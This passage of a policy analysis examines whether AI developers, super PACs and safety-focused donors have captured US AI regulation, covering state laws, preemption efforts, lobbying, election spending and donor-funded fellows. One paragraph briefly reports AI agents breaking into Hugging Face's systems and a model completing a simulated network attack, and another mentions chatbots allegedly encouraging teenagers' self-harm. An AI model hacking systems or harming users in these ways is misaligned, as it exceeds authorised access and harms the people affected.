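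The main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the smaller company in the example would pay nothing while the larger one paid its $5 million. A rival with $600 million in revenue would pay about 0.8 percent of it, so the laws could still burden a mid-sized challenger. SB 1047 would instead have exempted small developers through its cost threshold. Wiener had intended from the beginning to spare startups with less powerful models, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. His first draft might still have covered a startup that found a cheap way to match the best models.

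Rules on large developers can also hurt small ones indirectly. Many startups build products on open models from companies such as Meta. If liability led Meta to stop releasing open models, startups exempt from the law would still have to pay for closed models or train their own. Developers of closed models would then gain customers.

### Which accusation fits the evidence

If SB 1047 had protected large companies from competition, more of them would probably have supported it. OpenAI and Google both sold access to closed models and could have gained from a retreat by Meta, yet both opposed the bill. OpenAI's 2024 letter did not ask for a federal licensing system, which the two companies might have preferred because it could have kept out rivals without exposing OpenAI and Google to California's attorney general. The three federal bills it endorsed concerned support for the US AI Safety Institute,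 access to research resources, and education. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous".

Anthropic comes closer to the bootlegger in Yandle's story. It already had a safety framework, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than it cost rivals that had none. It also told Newsom that the bill would make companies publish policies that some had not adopted. But it described the bill as largely exempting smaller developers, so the rivals it had in mind were mostly other large ones. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and less state control over the contents of protocols, which would have reduced its rivals' costs as well as its own.

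The evidence therefore fits the first accusation, that companies weakened the rules, much better than the second. Large developers usually fought new duties, and both states ended up with lighter ones than their legislatures had first approved. Anthropic's letters are also reasonable evidence that a company's request contributed to particular changes in SB 1047. The case for capture is weaker on the fourth condition, harm to the public, because some of the changes may have made the rules more workable and the final bill required more outside auditing than the first draft.

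Repealing the state laws would also help competition less than the second accusation implies, because it would free the largest developers from duties that most startups never had.

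## Election spending and the campaign for a single US federal rule

Many AI developers and their investors have lobbied for a single federal law that would preempt (override) state laws like California's and New York's. Since August 2025, some have also funded a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

### Why developers want one rule

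State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that companies struggle to operate nationwide when states define AI products differently or make contradictory demands. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most.

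Contradictory state laws are a good reason for a national rule, but many state laws differ without contradicting each other. A developer that has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can comply with both laws by reporting within 72 hours.

Developers would also gain if the federal law were weaker than the state laws it replaced. Suppose Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident. If the federal law were a ceiling, New York could no longer require reports within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, and only states with weaker rules would have to change. A floor would protect people in every state, but companies would still face different rules unless Congress matched the strictest state.

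CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

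President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A state may still back down if it faces a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

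Industry pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its 2024 AI Act. The AI developer xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, according to EPIC, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". However, Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

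The White House also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a law much like California's SB 53. In February 2026 officials told the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". It faced no opposition in a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but by November Trahan was rewriting it to set a minimum standard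 that states could exceed.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that preemption through Congress will become far less likely.

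A strict federal law also looks unlikely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The administration keeps its executive order and task force (law firm Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms*, 2026). For the next two years, the states will probably keep their laws while the Justice Department decides which ones to challenge.

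### Advisers, lobbyists and public comments

In the December order, Trump also asked two advisers to recommend a law that would override state AI rules. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had been managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. People with such careers may share investors' views without being pressured, much as Kwak described in finance. But Trump may have chosen them because he already favoured light regulation, in which case their backgrounds explain little of the policy.

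OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their federal lobbying, though older technology companies still spend more:

| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At most about $3.2 million | $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | At most about $3.5 million | $5.64 million |
| Google | Probably over $12 million | Probably over $9.5 million |
| Microsoft | At least $8 million | At least $7 million |

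These totals combine half-year figures from the Financial Times, reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, with quarterly figures from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The 2025 amounts are limits calculated from those figures. Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, based on quarterly amounts in Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

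Lobbying totals can also differ because of accounting. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, while the main figures in the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying. It also reports that Nvidia spent $6 million in 2025.

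These totals do not separate spending on preemption from spending on other issues. In the third quarter, Anthropic also lobbied on child safety and export controls, and OpenAI on copyright and antitrust law.

Lobbyists mostly meet officials in private, but anyone can read the comments that companies submit on proposed federal rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after testing it on comments they had labelled by hand. They left out comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns.

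Tran and colleagues found that in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. This suggests that companies were not flooding agencies with technical material, since their comments would then probably have cited more of it than other people's. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

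These findings are evidence against information capture by overload, at least in public comments. They are much weaker evidence about companies withholding information, which worried more of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. A developer may cite nothing and still be an agency's only source on how its model behaves. Companies may also leave citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and they did not separate AI developers from other businesses.

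### The two super PAC networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. It resembles Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against candidates who favoured strict rules.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). According to an Intercept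 analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and more freedom for states to regulate. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group, which has an arm for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis in The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections. That condition limits the use of Anthropic's own money, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

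News organisations have published very different totals for the two networks, mostly because they counted different things:

| Count | Period | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, republished by NDTV Profit | Whole campaign | Public First, by its own figures | Over $63 million |
| Bloomberg, republished by NDTV Profit | Whole campaign | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
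| The Intercept, by Sledge | Published 29 October | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| TechCrunch, in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* | Published after the election | Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million |
| CNBC, in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* | Filings to 20 October | AI groups on both sides, federal candidates | About $78.5 million |

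The Intercept and TechCrunch totals are compatible, because one covers both networks' primary spending and the other covers only Leading the Future's. Bloomberg's totals are larger partly because they include the general election, when Leading the Future spent about $10 million more.

That still leaves a gap of roughly $17 million for Leading the Future. The network spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races would not include. Bloomberg may also have included overhead or issue advertising. Public First's total may include transfers to other groups, such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener.

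Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, or Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores, one of the main sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, than on any other candidate. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent between $8 million and $8.3 million against him, depending on the count, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, for a total of about $23 million. The Intercept counted $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent.

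Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but it is unclear whether its spending caused his defeat. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he might have lost without either group's spending. Polls taken before and after the attack advertisements, or a comparison between voters who saw them and similar voters who did not, would be better evidence of their effect. Leading the Future also failed to replace him with an opponent of AI regulation, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

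The race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### What the winners reveal about influence

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won, by Bloomberg's count, with two of the 48 races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. In the general election, Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, which helps explain its better record. If a donor backed 44 candidates who each had a 90 percent chance of winning and four who each had an even chance, about 42 of the 48 would be expected to win even if the donor spent nothing.

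Close races are a better test of whether the spending had an effect, and Leading the Future did badly in several. American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. But Democrats did well across the country, so these defeats do not prove that the money had no effect.

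A donor may still have good reason to support a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner may be more willing to listen afterwards. Such access is especially useful to a donor who wants to stop a bill, since 41 senators can usually block one. Researchers could test whether Leading the Future gained this kind of influence by comparing the AI votes of winners it supported with those of similar members it did not support. In an early setback for the network, Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida it supported, later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

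Spending against one candidate might also frighten others. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, says Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no recorded vote. Convincing evidence might include messages in which a legislator's staff cite the Bores race as a reason to drop or weaken a bill. Researchers could also check whether legislators facing competitive primaries stopped sponsoring AI bills after June 2026 while similar retiring colleagues continued.

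So far there is more evidence that legislators are defying the industry's election spending than that they are deterred by it. Fiefia unseated a state senator in June and plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI Act, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Over two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But most of these legislators care about the subject, and the spending would most easily deter those who care less.

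Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### Money for stricter rules

Public First reports that it spent more than the minimum total Bloomberg gave for Leading the Future. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

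Some observers see both networks as industry influence. Bloomberg called both "unabashed promoters of AI" that relied largely on technology money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counted victories by both networks' candidates as wins for Silicon Valley. The newsletter HR NEWS wrote that the side calling for tougher rules had its own donors and its own transparency problem.

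Their concern is reasonable. Wiener had granted some of Anthropic's requests on his first AI bill, and the company had endorsed his second. A network whose donors included Anthropic's chief executive then helped him reach Congress. As a new member, he might consult the company before consulting its critics.

Public First has not yet won a federal law, and Anthropic would itself have to obey any stricter rules. Leading the Future's donors have so far failed to get preemption through Congress, and it is now less likely to pass than before they started spending. On the present evidence, then, neither network has captured federal AI law. But most people who worry about AI for other reasons, such as their jobs or electricity bills, cannot afford a super PAC, and a contest between two groups of technology donors does not necessarily represent them.

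## Safety-focused donors and the choice of which AI risks to examine

Donors who worry about AI funded research groups, think tanks and fellowships long before they funded election campaigns. These organisations advise governments and sometimes provide them with staff. Critics say the money has led officials to concentrate on catastrophes that may never happen and neglect people whom AI already harms, and that this focus benefits the largest developers.

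Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give to the causes that do the most good per dollar, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains. The movement is known for its concern with existential risks, such as the danger that powerful AI could wipe out humanity.

### The main funder and its ties to Anthropic

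Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion.

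The organisation compares causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little philanthropic money they already attract, and what additional funding could achieve. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when few others did. It argues that competing companies will spend too little on safety because developers benefit immediately from making their models more capable, while other people bear much of the risk.

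Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. It funds work on less catastrophic effects of AI on a much smaller scale. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

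The table lists some of its larger or more disputed grants:

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Policy research | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in government and think tanks | $2.9 million | Start-up funding |
| RAND Corporation | Research on AI and biosecurity | Over $15 million | 2023 |
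| Resolution | Research on making AI follow human intentions | $160 million | Approved in 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Technical research on AI safety | Over $70 million | Two years from 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | $68 million | Three years from 2026 |

Open Philanthropy has had close ties to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025) and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He therefore no longer profits personally if Anthropic grows, but his charity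 would have more to give away.

Those ties may strengthen. Semafor's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that planned stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects to handle a good deal of that money. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is therefore coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. A critic who relies on such grants might hesitate to recommend a rule that would sharply reduce a donor's wealth, even if the donor never asked them to hold back.

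### Fellows in Congress and the White House

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico suggested that the fellows might sympathise with large AI developers because of Open Philanthropy's ties to them, or might steer officials towards distant risks.

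The fellows came through the Horizon Institute, which trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, they work in places including Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense, RAND and the Brookings Institution. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's start-up money came from Open Philanthropy.

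Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it and Horizon were separate organisations. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed Politico's reporting.

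Levine's answer deals with direct control, but a donor can also influence policy by funding an organisation that already shares its priorities. Even so, a list of placements does not show that policy changed. Better evidence would be a bill whose text moved towards the funder's published views after a fellow worked on it, and testimony that the fellow prompted the change. Congress also needs technical staff, and a fellow from a nonprofit may have fewer conflicts of interest than one paid by a developer.

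The Washington Examiner later obtained documents about a similar arrangement in the White House. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy ultimately paid him.

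Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. The newspaper suggests a link because Moskovitz had funded CSET and invested in Anthropic. But Anthropic sent its letter after Buchanan had done his work, so the letter shows that the company supported the policy but doesn't show that the company or Moskovitz had asked for it. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper also notes that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them.

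### RAND and Biden's executive order

Matheny went on to lead RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

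Citing Politico, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That section contained the order's requirement to report safety tests and its instruction to NIST to develop safety standards. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it.

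RAND described a smaller role for itself. One spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Another, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND's purpose was to research important topics and share its findings with policymakers. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

The dated testimony and the reported drafts make it likely that RAND influenced the order. They are much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy did, because RAND's researchers might have made the same recommendations without its money. Comparing RAND's advice before and after the grants would help settle this, as would correspondence in which Open Philanthropy discussed the order. Matheny had another tie to the industry. In September 2023, he was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

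Cruz claimed more than his evidence supported. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that the order protected established AI companies, but it required those companies to hand over their test results. In part of his letter, he attacked what he considered government censorship, which had little to do with RAND's advice on testing.

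In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee raised concerns about how research from groups like RAND might affect NIST's work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). A small agency with a large new task may rely on whichever outside experts are ready to help, and donors had paid many of those experts to prepare.

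### Three objections to the focus on catastrophe

Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, a research group, object that focusing on future catastrophes draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, false information and deepfake pornography. The journal Nature made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that replies to the editorial). Officials have limited time for hearings and limited money for research, so work on rogue AI could leave less of both for work on discrimination.

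Others argue that fear of catastrophe helps developers. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. And if only careful experts can build such models safely, governments may require a licence that few companies can get. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that "there will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime". She thought Open Philanthropy was promoting licensing, and that licensing would entrench existing monopolies.

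A third group accuses companies of spreading fear on purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials consider existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR, which tests AI models, for their ties to effective altruism.

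These objections depend on causal claims that are hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, notes that the argument about hype requires two steps. Talk of existential risk must increase hype and investment, and the hype must then draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe. Even if the talk did increase investment, a larger industry might lead people to pay more attention to its present harms.

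Developers have also cited present harms to argue against rules on catastrophic harms, as OpenAI did when it opposed California's SB 1047. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for licences fits Raji's objection better, but by 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before release.

The charge of fear-mongering was easier to make when the dangers were mostly hypothetical. Since then, a model has completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in a test by Britain's institute, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems. Donors fund Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but taxpayers fund the British institute. These results make it reasonable for governments to examine hacking by AI, but they do not show how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which nobody has measured.

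Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either, and their leading concerns include both a possible catastrophe and a harm that has already begun. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent.

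### Whether fear of catastrophe reduces other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the displacement objection on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people (3,000 in February 2024, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June). All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

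One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

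Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, five-point scale | Up 0.18 (first experiment) | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
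| Likelihood, ten-point scale | Up 0.36, not significant after correction (second experiment) | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact, ten-point scale | Down 0.42, on the edge of significance (second experiment) | Up 0.11, not significant |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the displacement objection. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will produce striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect might be real, but it did not reappear in the third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, though they expected both to have a similar impact if they occurred.

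A person can become more afraid of AI catastrophe without becoming less worried about deepfakes. But if a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends three on bioweapons, it has only seven left for other risks. A foundation's budget and a young researcher's career are limited in the same way. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or funders, and five headlines are a poor approximation of years of meetings with experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to research money and regulators' attention.

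To find out whether legislators were distracted, researchers could count the hearings, bills and staff hours that legislatures devoted to each kind of risk before and after donors began funding fellows. They would also have to check whether the total grew. If hearings on catastrophe rose from none to five while hearings on discrimination stayed at ten, the new topic would not have displaced the old one, although some of those five hearings might otherwise have been about discrimination.

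The EU's code of practice comes closest to a real case of safety-focused donors displacing other risks. Its drafters moved large-scale discrimination to the optional risks, but it was Google and Microsoft that asked for that change. Donors concerned about catastrophe may have helped make the compulsory risks prominent, but this does not show that they got discrimination made optional.

### Which risks researchers study

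Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of language models, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular uses and harms.

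The companies' safety research concentrated on work done before a model's release, especially testing and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', covered the areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk once people use a model:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
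|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The researchers split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six for every company paper on medicine or misinformation. Companies published a relatively large share of the papers on hallucinations, perhaps because customers will not pay for a model that makes things up. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots, although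 families had already sued one company over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The 4 percent figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, only about 16 percent of which concerned safety at all. The keyword search also counted papers that merely used AI in a sensitive field, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The search could also miss relevant papers that used other words. Companies may also study harms without publishing the results, which would be a problem for regulators because outsiders have little access to data on how people use the models.

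Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk, but their counts cannot separate the effects of the two. A company has a commercial reason to avoid publishing evidence that its chatbot is addictive, whatever its staff believe about extinction. Research on testing and alignment can also reduce present harms, for instance by making a model less likely to flatter a user who is in distress. Universities neglected many of the same areas, which suggests a lack of data may matter as much as either incentives or ideology.

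Other donors also choose which risks to examine. Strauss and colleagues thank the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for funding. Anyone who discounts research because Open Philanthropy paid for it should apply the same standard to their work, though the funding does not discredit their findings.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found in *Brainrot* that papers on false information, discrimination and hate speech outnumbered those on malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons at leading AI conferences. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that concern about catastrophe dominates AI research as a whole. The clearest gap was in research on harm to thinking or mental health, which only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with. None covered deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the work.

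Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, including that such harms are hard to detect, that companies profit from heavy use of their products, and that academics tend to follow industry's research. They present these reasons as their own views, not as findings from their keyword search. They do not mention the influence of donors who fear catastrophe, though a funder looking for neglected risks might count these harms among them.

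### How the capture test applies to donors

The first three of the four conditions for capture apply equally to donors and companies. Open Philanthropy has said it wants technical and policy safeguards against catastrophe. Its grants to think tanks and fellowships are an identifiable means of pursuing them. RAND's part in the executive order is reasonable evidence that policy then moved in that direction, although it is unclear how much the donor's money contributed.

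The fourth condition, that the result served the industry at the public's expense, does not fit a donor that sells nothing. Critics can adapt it by treating the donors as an interest group of their own, as Carpenter and Moss allow for activists who value safety more than the public does. They would then have to show that the public lost something because officials gave catastrophe too much weight. Public opinion alone cannot settle that, because people may underestimate an unfamiliar danger or exaggerate one that donors have paid others to publicise.

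Critics can also suspect that developers gained influence through the donors. That suspicion was fair while Moskovitz personally held a valuable stake in Anthropic, and it will remain fair if Anthropic's shareholders become major funders of AI policy groups. To support it, critics would need evidence that the resulting rules helped Anthropic more than they hurt it, and that the donors' financial interest affected the advice. The 2023 order required Anthropic to report its test results to the government, and Trump revoked the order before anyone could see whether it had harmed smaller rivals.

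On this evidence, safety-focused donors have influenced which problems American officials consider, and RAND probably influenced the text of an important order, but neither case meets the full test for capture. Such influence would be easier to judge if think tanks and fellowship programmes disclosed their donors' holdings in AI companies whenever they advised officials. Congress could also pay for more technical staff of its own, who would not depend on developers or safety-focused donors for funding.

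## Benchmarks and danger thresholds set or paid for by AI developers

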